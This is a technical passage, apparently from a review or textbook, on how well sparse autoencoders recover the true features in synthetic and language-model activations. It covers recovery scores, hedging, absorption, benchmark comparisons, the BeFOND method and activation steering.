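Researchers can compute explained variance without knowing the true features. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. When the true features are known, researchers can also score the directions and activity of the latents.

Scoring directions starts with a table of cosines, which are the dot products of the latents' directions with the true ones once all have length 1. In this invented example, three latents face three features:

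| | French | Past tense | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Latent 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute cosine between latents and features when they are paired one to one to make the total as large as possible. The best of the six possible pairings here matches latent 1 with sentiment, latent 2 with French and latent 3 with past tense. Its total is 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.50 = 2.05, so the MCC is 2.05/3, or 0.68. Latent 1 has a higher cosine with French (0.90), but pairing them leaves latent 2 with at most 0.20, and the best total is then 0.90 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 1.70. For large tables, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

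Uniqueness is the number of different features that are closest to the latents, divided by the number of latents. The closest feature is French for latents 1 and 2 and sentiment for latent 3, so uniqueness is 2/3, or 0.67.

A third score counts a feature as recovered if any latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Only the French feature meets this threshold, so recovery is 0.33. This score does not require a one-to-one pairing, so a single latent could count for two similar features. The three scores give 0.68, 0.67 and 0.33 for the same table, so a recovery figure means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

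If a sparse autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, the MCC averages only over the latents, so the autoencoder can get a perfect MCC while missing most of the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score activity by treating each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Suppose French is active on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and the latent is active on 120, of which 80 are French. Its precision, the share of its activations that are on French inputs, is 80/120 or 0.67. Its recall, the share of French inputs on which it is active, is 80/100 or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.67 × 0.80/(0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, and is high only if both are high. As the triangle showed, a latent can have the right direction and still be a poor detector.

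### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used this kind of ground truth to argue that current autoencoders fail at their main task. They thought earlier synthetic tests were too easy, because these typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas autoencoders for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Their dataset therefore has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features are active at a time, independently of each other, with strengths mostly between 0.6 and 1.6. They gave the autoencoders favorable settings that matched the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

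In the constant-probability version of the experiment, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the variable-probability version, frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents seen in language models. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with the closest latent was above 0.8. This threshold is demanding, since the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.35.

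| Autoencoder | Recovered, constant probability | Recovered, variable probability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 9% (297 features) |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% (3 features) | 7% (225 features) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% (1 feature) | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance in the constant version and 71% in the variable one. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while finding almost none of the features.

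TopK is an exception. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders recover only 9% of true features, and they put the TopK results in an appendix. In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, they limit the claim to three of the four architectures. They suggest that TopK's simpler selection rule may be more stable in this setting, but they have not confirmed why it does so much better than BatchTopK, which differs only in applying the limit per batch.

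The percentages for the variable version are easier to interpret alongside how often each feature is active, because the autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features. In the frequency distribution used, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all the times any feature is active. The most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so the features that TopK missed, though more than half of the total, account for only about 1%.

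This happens because assigning a latent to a rare feature barely reduces the loss. A feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active, so the rarest feature contributes about 1/20,000 as much as the most common one. Such features can be ignored when the goal is to reconstruct activations, but not when the goal is to find a particular rare feature.

### How well random directions reconstruct

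An explained variance of 0.67 sounds respectable, but a rough calculation suggests that directions chosen at random would do almost as well.

In 100 dimensions, the dot products between an activation of length 1 and 3,200 random directions unrelated to the true ones have a standard deviation of 0.1. The 20 largest all exceed about 0.25, and their squares add up to about 1.61. With those 20 dot products as latent values, the weighted sum of the 20 directions has a dot product of about 1.61 with the activation and a squared length of about 4.06. After the best rescaling, this sum explains 1.61²/4.06, or about 64%, of the activation's squared length.

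This works because the autoencoder has 3,200 directions available. For any activation, some of them will by chance point roughly the same way, and 20 of those are enough to rebuild much of it. The calculation doesn't depend on how the activations arose, so it applies equally to both versions of the experiment.

The true directions would not do much better. If all 20 active features have strength 1, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.45, as calculated earlier. Many of the 3,180 inactive features therefore give higher readings than the active ones. If the encoder keeps the 20 largest readings, only about seven of them belong to active features. By a similar estimate, the explained variance is roughly 0.71.

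Explained variance here therefore ranges only from about 0.64 for random directions to about 0.71 for perfect ones, which leaves little room to separate success from failure. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored 0.67 in the constant version. If the estimate is right, the true directions would have given them a lower loss than the directions they found, so training failed to reach the true directions even though the loss favoured them.

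TopK recovered 99.9% of directions, but that does not make its latents good detectors. By this estimate, a one-step encoder would produce about two false positives for every true positive.

### Is the task too hard?

It is unclear from these numbers whether any method could succeed on this dataset. For k = 20 and d = 3,200, the earlier formula for basis pursuit, C × k ln(d/k), gives a width of about 101 × C. The layer has 100 dimensions, so it reaches that width only if the constant C is less than about 1.

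*Living on the edge* (2013) contains a theorem that replaces the unknown constant with a specific threshold. For random directions, basis pursuit and similar methods go from usually failing to usually succeeding when the width reaches a number called the statistical dimension. *Compressed Sensing for Finite-Valued Signals* (2016) gives a recipe for an upper bound on this number. Applied to basis pursuit, the recipe leads to

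k(1 + τ²) + 2(d − k)[(1 + τ²)Q(τ) − τφ(τ)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at τ, Q is the chance of a value above τ, and τ is whatever number makes the total smallest. For this dataset the best τ is about 2.1, and the total is 108 + 27 = 135 dimensions. Feature values in the experiment are never negative, and a method that uses this fact can drop the factor of 2, which lowers the result to about 117.

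So 100 dimensions is near or past the limit for basis pursuit, even with the true directions supplied. This limit is approximate because the formula gives an upper bound and the switch is gradual in a problem this small. The number of active features also varies between inputs. About a fifth of the inputs in the constant version have 16 or fewer active features, and for those the non-negative formula gives a width just under 100.

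This limit applies to one family of methods, and the activations still determine which features are active. Any 40 of the random directions are linearly independent, so two different sets of 20 features can never produce the same activation. An exhaustive search would find the right set, but it would have to check about 5 × 10⁵¹ candidates.

A method can also learn feature directions well from activations that it cannot read accurately one at a time. Each feature in the constant version is active on one input in 160. Over many inputs that share one feature, the interference from the others mostly averages out and the common direction remains. TopK's 99.9% is evidence that this happens. The directions were therefore possible to find, but the crowded dataset may still be partly why the other three autoencoders failed, since training has to start from latent readings that are mostly interference.

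*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates the two problems in experiments on other synthetic data. Given the true directions, FISTA, an algorithm that solves a new sparse-recovery problem step by step for every activation, recovered the feature values almost perfectly at every size tested, even on combinations of features absent from training. Sparse autoencoders failed on such combinations, and controlled comparisons showed that this was mainly because of the directions they had learned rather than their one-step encoders. A classical method that uses FISTA while learning the directions did better with few features but also failed with many.

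A better readout can still help when the directions are imperfect. In the same work, running a search for each activation with learned directions detected concepts better than TopK autoencoders did on all eight datasets tried with the language model Gemma-2-2B.

### Random baselines on language models

Nobody can count recovered features in a language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on learning the right directions at all. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B using 500 million tokens of web text, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

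- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at random starting values
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values
- a frozen encoder, whose probes stay random while the decoder and the thresholds learn

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the one or five most relevant latents. Guessing scores 0.50. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

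| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Another test measured interpretability. A language model described each latent based on the passages where that latent was most active, then used the description to predict whether the latent would be active on other passages. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

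Measurements with the frozen decoder confirm the estimate about random directions. For 160 of 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation predicts an explained variance of 0.41, and directions drawn uniformly at random gave 0.43 at layer 12 and 0.40 at layer 19. The 0.57 in the table comes from random directions drawn to match how real activations vary. Random directions explain much less variance here than in the synthetic experiment, and the trained autoencoder's 0.85 is far above their level, so the synthetic experiment's 0.67 cannot be compared directly with the 0.85 here.

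Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability, probing and editing, but no single baseline does so on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is weaker at probing. With five latents, every baseline falls clearly behind trained autoencoders.

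The soft-frozen decoder, which did best overall, can still learn a great deal about the model's features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can aim at almost any feature. The direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, compared with around 0.02 for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within the allowed range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that these latents cannot align with the model's features. Their calculation rules out a close match, but not this partial alignment.

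Shi and colleagues also point out that each baseline still trains everything except the frozen part. Interpretability and probing tests depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder. The good scores of those two show that these tests are a weak check on decoder directions, but not that random latents are meaningful. The baseline with a frozen encoder is a more direct test of whether random latents are meaningful, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

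The editing result is limited to one layer. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, trained autoencoders and baselines all scored around 0.5, so the test could not distinguish them. Shi and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, an older language model. The task was to edit only a few latents to change which of two names the model used to complete a sentence. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder did markedly worse on this task than trained ones.

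In the later version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new autoencoder train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each score separately.

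## How frequency, correlation and hierarchy affect recovery

The test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions was hard mainly because the features were so crowded. They were also independent of each other, unlike features in text. Correlation and hierarchy can make a sparse autoencoder learn the wrong latents even without crowding. Most of the small experiments below use perpendicular feature directions, so the features don't interfere with each other. The autoencoders still learn the wrong latents, usually because those latents give a lower training loss than the true features would.

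### Rare features

The autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* mostly missed rare features, because these contribute little to the loss. On SynthSAEBench, autoencoders of the recommended size have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and miss the rest.

Adding latents doesn't fully solve the problem, because rare features are also slow to learn. Ordinary gradient descent corrects a latent's direction only on inputs where the latent is active, so the average correction is proportional to how often the latent is active. The assigned frequencies in SynthSAEBench range from 0.4 to 0.0005, so for the same error in direction, the rarest feature gets an average correction 800 times smaller than the most common one.

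Most autoencoders train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates, which removes part of this gap in learning speed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* calculates that, for frequencies that follow a power law, Adam still leaves a gap of at least the square root of the frequency ratio, which would be about 28 for a ratio of 800. The calculation is simplified, since it treats the latent values as already known and Adam's rescaling as fixed.

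### Correlated features and too few latents

An autoencoder with too few latents can also reduce its error by mixing correlated features into one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this hedging in *Feature Hedging* and studied it in the smallest case, with two features and one latent. The features had perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and feature 1 was active on a quarter of inputs. Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1.

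| Relation between the features | Feature 2's frequency when feature 1 is on | Feature 2's frequency when feature 1 is off | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Feature 1 |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | The same mixture, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

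For the hierarchical case, a calculation that leaves out the autoencoder's constants shows why mixing the two features in one latent reduces error. Feature 1 is active alone on 20% of inputs, and both features are active on 5%. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever it occurs, so the average squared error is 0.05.

Tilting the latent towards feature 2 by an angle θ changes the error to sin²θ when feature 1 is alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are active. A small tilt raises the error by about θ² on inputs with feature 1 alone and lowers it by about 2θ on inputs with both. Some tilt therefore always reduces the average error, however rarely the two features occur together. The best angle here is about 13 degrees, which lowers the average error to 0.038. The latent then contains 0.24 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, close to the ratio of about a quarter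 that Chanin and colleagues measured in the trained autoencoder.

If the child were active on three-quarters of the parent's inputs instead of a fifth, the same calculation would give a ratio of 0.85, and the latent would be almost an even mixture.

When the features were independent, the decoder's constant term learned feature 2's direction at a strength of 0.2, the feature's average value. Tilting the latent would not have helped further, because feature 1 carries no information about feature 2 beyond that average.

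A stronger L1 penalty prevents the mixing only when feature 2 can occur alone. A latent that contains some of feature 2 then also activates on inputs where feature 2 occurs alone, and the L1 term penalizes those activations. In a hierarchy there are no such inputs, so the penalty doesn't help. It doesn't help with negative correlation either, because subtracting some of feature 2 never makes the latent active more often.

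With two latents, the autoencoder learned both correlated features correctly, so hedging comes from correlation combined with a shortage of latents. Chanin and colleagues expect this combination in nearly every autoencoder trained on a language model, since even very large autoencoders seem to miss features.

### Too few active latents

An autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still activate too few of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a dataset with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

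A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, so any errors had to come from training. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0. When the correlations were negative, that component was negative.

This happens for the same reason as hedging. If two features are active but only one latent is allowed to be, tilting that latent towards the missing feature reduces the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the expected error, so small steps that reduce the error lead away from it.

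Negative correlations are a particular concern because most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", although the two are unrelated.

A larger test compared autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 on data with 50 perpendicular features and a true L0 of 11. Only the autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all the features. Many latents were still correct at 18, but at 5 every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the most affected.

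Yet the mixed autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error than an autoencoder with the 50 correct directions. With both limited to an L0 of 5, their average squared errors were 2.73 and 4.88. Researchers often compare methods by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lowest curve. On these plots, a method that found the exact features would look worse than one that mixed them whenever L0 was below its true value.

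Setting L0 too low early in training can also do lasting damage. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at 20 and gradually lowered L0 to 11, the autoencoder learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. This suggests that someone who doesn't know the correct value should start high and lower L0 gradually.

They also propose a way to estimate the correct L0 without knowing the features. Latents that contain parts of the same features have overlapping directions, so the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents should be lowest when the latents mix features least. In the test with 50 features, it was lowest at an L0 of 11.

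### Absorption

A hierarchy can also cause absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a language model in which a latent for words that start with S activates on most of them but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead, and its direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction.

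Suppose a child feature is active 30% of the time its parent is active, and never without it. Both have strength 1 when active, and their directions, p for the parent and c for the child, are perpendicular. The obvious solution is one latent for p and one for c, but an autoencoder can also use one for "parent alone" and one for "parent plus child". The "parent alone" latent has direction p, and its value is the dot product of the activation with p − c, which is 1 when only the parent is active and 0 when both are. The "parent plus child" latent has direction (p + c)/√2 and value √2 when both are active.

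| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per parent activation | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Sum of latent values per parent activation | 1.3 | 1.12 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 70% |
| F1 of the parent latent | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Cosine of the other latent with the child | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation exactly, so they have the same explained variance. The absorbing solution uses fewer active latents and a smaller sum of values, so an L1 penalty favours it. TopK and similar methods also favour it, because it frees active latents to reconstruct other features.

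Of the two absorbing latents, the parent latent has the correct direction and no false alarms, but it misses 30% of the parent's occurrences. The other latent detects the child perfectly but has the wrong direction, so adding that direction to an activation would add the parent and the child in equal amounts.

Chanin and colleagues observed this when they trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty on four features. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the latents for that pair showed the pattern above, while the other two latents were still correct.

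Equal strengths make the example unusually clean. In another run, the parent's strength varied around 1, and absorption was only partial:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values are consistent if the child latent's direction has length 1. At a value of 1.27, the child latent supplies the child at full strength and the parent at about 0.78. The parent latent supplies the remaining 0.22, or 0.12 when the parent's strength is 0.90. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the child latent already supplies more than that, and the parent latent turns off because it cannot go below zero. Using the parent latent's value as the parent's strength would therefore give 0.22 for a feature that is fully active.

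When the hierarchy was not strict, with the child occurring without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still dropped to 0.67 on inputs with both features.

Absorption is different from feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one general latent with several specific ones. For example, Chanin and colleagues found an autoencoder with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. A researcher can combine the two to detect every word that starts with L. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and seems to work, and the cases it misses may be spread over many specific latents.

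### Features that occur in pairs

A sparsity penalty can favour combined latents even when neither feature implies the other. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a forum post, reports an early test of this. Its data imitate objects with a colour and a shape, such as a green circle. Each input contains one feature from each of two sets of two. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions and stored each set as an antipodal pair, with its two features pointing in opposite directions along their own axis.

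Autoencoders trained on these activations mostly learned the four diagonals, each representing one combination of features. When the two active features always had equal strength, only one of five runs in the main comparison found any true feature. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the combinations even more consistently.

The L1 penalty explains this. If the two active features have strengths a and b, the values of the latents for the true features sum to a + b. The diagonal latents also reconstruct the activation exactly, but their values sum to √2 times the larger strength. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sums average 1.00 for the true features and 0.94 for the diagonals, so the diagonals have a slightly lower penalty on average.

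The experimenters also made 75% of the inputs contain only one feature. More autoencoders then found the true features, but some still failed. The same estimate now gives an average penalty of 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals. Since the loss is lower for the true features, the remaining failures probably come from training getting stuck.

Adding a penalty on overlap between latents didn't help. The diagonals are the true directions rotated by 45 degrees. The rotation doesn't change the angles between them, so a penalty that depends only on those angles has the same value for both solutions.

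Two sets of two features are an extreme case, because there are as many combinations as features. Two sets of ten would have 20 features and 100 combinations, and each combination would be much rarer than a single feature. The experimenters expected autoencoders to find the true features in such data but had not tested this.

### Trading absorption for hedging

Changing the number of latents reduces one problem and makes another worse:

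| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | Lower reconstruction error | Fewer or weaker active latents |
| What it requires | Correlated features, one of which has no latent | A parent and child that both have latents |
| What makes it worse | Fewer latents | More latents |
| Effect on the parent latent | Its probe and direction both include some of the child | Its probe excludes the child, but its direction is correct |

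Matryoshka autoencoders avoid much of the absorption because their first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the latent for "dog" is in that group and the one for "golden retriever" is not, turning "dog" off for golden retrievers would increase the group's error. But the first group is in effect a small autoencoder with too few latents, so it tends to hedge.

Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's probe, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues balanced the two effects so that they cancelled. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on a parent feature with three children and varied the weight on the loss of the inner group, which held only one latent. The autoencoder absorbed at a weight of 0, hedged at a very large weight, and learned nearly perfect latents at 0.25.

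They had to find that weight by trial and error, which was possible because they knew the true features. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every parent and child in a dataset.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench combines all these properties with superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it to test five types of autoencoder, each with the recommended 4,096 latents: standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained every type with five random seeds at each setting.

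Reconstruction was a poor guide to which method had found the features. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1 scores, although they reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well.

No method came close to full recovery. A Matryoshka autoencoder had the best F1, about 0.88. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes an artificial autoencoder that gets a perfect score with 4,096 latents by using the true directions and values of the 4,096 most common features.

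Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, so neither a high nor a low setting gave good detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for most further tests because it worked well for most methods. That is below the dataset's true L0 of 34, but it matches the number of active features that 4,096 latents can cover.

Logistic regression probes trained on the true labels show how much better a detector could be. With one probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, the average F1 was 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the autoencoder. Each probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the same kind of calculation determines whether a JumpReLU latent is active. The form of the encoder therefore cannot explain most of the gap. A more likely cause is that training without labels leads to the wrong probes. The comparison is slightly uneven, because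 the autoencoder's score is an average over latents, and several latents can match the same feature.

Some of the Matryoshka autoencoder's weakness at low L0 came from dead latents, which activated occasionally but too rarely to be useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dead latents with a separate auxiliary loss for each nested group, which improved the scores, especially at low L0.

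They then changed one property of the dataset at a time, with these results:

- **Correlation strength.** Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every type except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1, as hedging would predict. The effect on MCC was mixed.
- **Number of shared correlation patterns.** Varying this from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.
- **Depth of the hierarchy.** Trees with six levels below the root and two children per feature produced the same ranking as the standard trees.
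- **Spread of feature strengths.** A wide spread improved MCC but lowered F1, because strong activations make a direction easier to learn while weak ones are hard to tell from interference. Standard L1 autoencoders had the best MCC here, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

Correlation may still harm recovery, even though its measured effect was small. The hierarchy is itself a strong form of correlation and was present throughout, so it may have hidden the effect of the weaker random correlations.

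### A conflicting ranking

In an appendix to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka had the lowest recovery score. They used L0 values of 20 and 100, and scored recovery by taking each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent and averaging over features.

| Autoencoder | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 100 | Explained variance, L0 of 20 |
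|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.77 |

Matryoshka's position contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, but TopK's lead doesn't, because they did not test TopK. The two groups used different recovery scores. Korznikov and colleagues also kept the training settings from their own dataset, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted theirs for this one. The settings could explain much of the difference, given how much the dead latents mattered, but neither group has tested this.

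Every type also recovered more at an L0 of 100 than at 20, even though 100 is about three times the true value. This fits the finding that an L0 that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, but the small experiments gave no reason to expect 100 to do so well. For now, the claim that Matryoshka autoencoders recover features best holds only for the training procedure and scores that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used.

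### Matching Pursuit and superposition

Matching Pursuit scored poorly even though its step-by-step encoding should help with interference, as it did in the triangle example. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features at 16,384 and L0 at 25. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions.

As overlap increased, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit but fell for the other four types. Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 also fell, so it reconstructed the activations better but found the features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it exploits the accidental overlap between directions, which they call superposition noise.

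The earlier estimate for random directions shows how large this effect could be. Choosing the best 25 of 4,096 random directions in a single step would explain about 12% of an activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 21% in 768 and 45% in 256. Matching Pursuit is especially good at using chance matches because, after each subtraction, it searches all its directions again for the one that best fits what remains.

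A procedure that works well when given the true directions can work badly when it also has to learn them. If the true directions are fixed, subtracting one feature makes the others easier to read. But if the procedure can reconstruct well with almost any directions, training does little to correct them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why simple one-step encoders have been hard to beat.

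### BeFOND

BeFOND, a newer method, shows that choosing latents in several steps doesn't always lead to this result. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduced it in October 2026. BeFOND has no encoder. Instead, for each activation, it repeatedly updates its estimate of the probability that each latent is on. Latents with overlapping directions suppress each other, so once one latent accounts for a piece of evidence, that evidence no longer counts towards another.

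In the earlier example with French and positive sentiment, whose directions overlap by 0.6, a cheerful English sentence in the present tense gives a reading of 0.6 for French. Once the sentiment latent is fully on, subtracting its contribution brings the French reading to zero, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

The paper also proves a limit on one-step encoders, assuming independent on/off features and activations with Gaussian noise. If two features have directions that are neither perpendicular nor parallel, no single weighted sum of the activation, whatever function follows it, gives the exact probability that one of them is active. This limit applies to JumpReLU latents and to BatchTopK latents once their threshold is fixed, but not to TopK latents, because whether a TopK latent is active depends on all the others. Good approximations are still possible. The logistic regression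 probes, which also use a single weighted sum, reached an F1 of 0.974.

BeFOND's other change is meant to help with rare features. Its updates roughly divide out how often each latent is active, so that it learns rare and common features at similar speeds. In theory, the speeds are exactly equal if the latents' average inferred activity, including how often they are active together, matches the model's predictions.

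The researchers compared BeFOND with BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders, and with another iterative method that learned its directions using Adam. With 4,096 latents, BeFOND had the highest MCC at every number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Its score fell only modestly as overlap increased, and it had no dead latents. Removing the suppression between latents reduced recovery, more so when overlap was greater.

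In another test, the researchers gave every method 16,384 latents, one for each feature. This showed whether the methods could learn rare features when there were enough latents for all of them. BeFOND had the best MCC, average F1 and F1 on the rarest quarter of features. Versions that used ordinary gradients, which the researchers tuned separately, recovered less and needed more updates.

These results are preliminary. They come from three random seeds per method and a modified dataset, in which a child's strength no longer depends on its parent's. This change may favour BeFOND, because its latents are either on or off and have no separate strength. The comparison also leaves out the two most relevant methods to compare, Matching Pursuit, which also works in steps, and TopK, which did best in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. David Chanin, who co-designed the benchmark, is one of the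 researchers behind BeFOND, and no other group has yet repeated the work. BeFOND also takes more computation, because it revises its estimates several times for every activation.

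## Steering one attribute without changing others

The recovery tests described so far measure whether a method finds the right directions. Controlling a model also requires changing one attribute of its output without changing the others, and a direction that scores well on recovery can still fail to do this.

### Adding a vector and setting a latent

The simplest way to steer is to add a vector v to a layer's activation h while the model runs:

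h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and the later layers then work with h′ instead of h.

Someone who has a sparse autoencoder can set a latent instead. The experimenter encodes the activation, replaces latent i's value zᵢ with a chosen value t, decodes the result and usually adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder only adds up directions, this gives

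h′ = h + (t − zᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. Setting a latent therefore also adds a vector, but the amount depends on the input. With t = 10, an input on which the latent is off gets ten units of the direction, and an input on which it already has a value of 8 gets two.

### Where side effects come from

Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions of length 1, each scaled by the feature's strength, and later layers read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. Adding feature i's true direction at strength 5 changes the reading of feature j by 5 times the cosine between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.15, the reading of j rises by 0.75, the same interference that would occur if the input itself had raised feature i's strength by 5.

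In SynthSAEBench, a typical feature's largest overlap with any other feature is about 0.15, and most pairs overlap far less. If two features overlap by 0.036, as expected for random directions in 768 dimensions, a push of strength 5 along one moves the reading of the other by only 0.18.

In a trained model, researchers often estimate the direction by subtracting one average activation from another, as in the earlier French example. They call this estimate the difference of means. Each activation is a sum over features, so the difference is too:

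v = Σⱼ (average of fⱼ with i − average of fⱼ without i) wⱼ

If feature j has strength sⱼ whenever it is active, its average in a group of inputs is sⱼ times the share of the group in which it is active. Let gⱼ be the co-occurrence gap, meaning the share of inputs with i that also have j, minus the share of inputs without i that have j. For i itself the gap is 1, so

v = sᵢwᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} sⱼgⱼwⱼ

The vector for attribute i contains every other attribute j in proportion to how much more often j occurs with i than without it.

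Take strengths of 5, a cosine of 0.15 and a gap of 0.4, as when j occurs in 60% of the texts with i and 20% of the rest. Adding v changes the reading of j by

5 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.4 = 0.75 + 2 = 2.75

The reading of i rises by 5.3, so the side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. Most of the side effect comes from the data rather than from superposition.

The 0.75 is a false reading because feature j's strength has not changed, and a threshold or a better readout could ignore it. The 2 is a real change: feature j is now active at 40% of its usual strength, and no readout can tell this apart from feature j activity that the input produced.

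The remedies differ as well. Choosing texts so that j is equally common in both groups removes the gap, but this works only for attributes that somebody has thought of and labelled. Steering with wᵢ − 0.15wⱼ cancels the overlap, which leaves the reading of j unchanged and reduces the effect on i by only 2%. This correction cannot protect every feature at once when the other features' directions span the whole space, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them.

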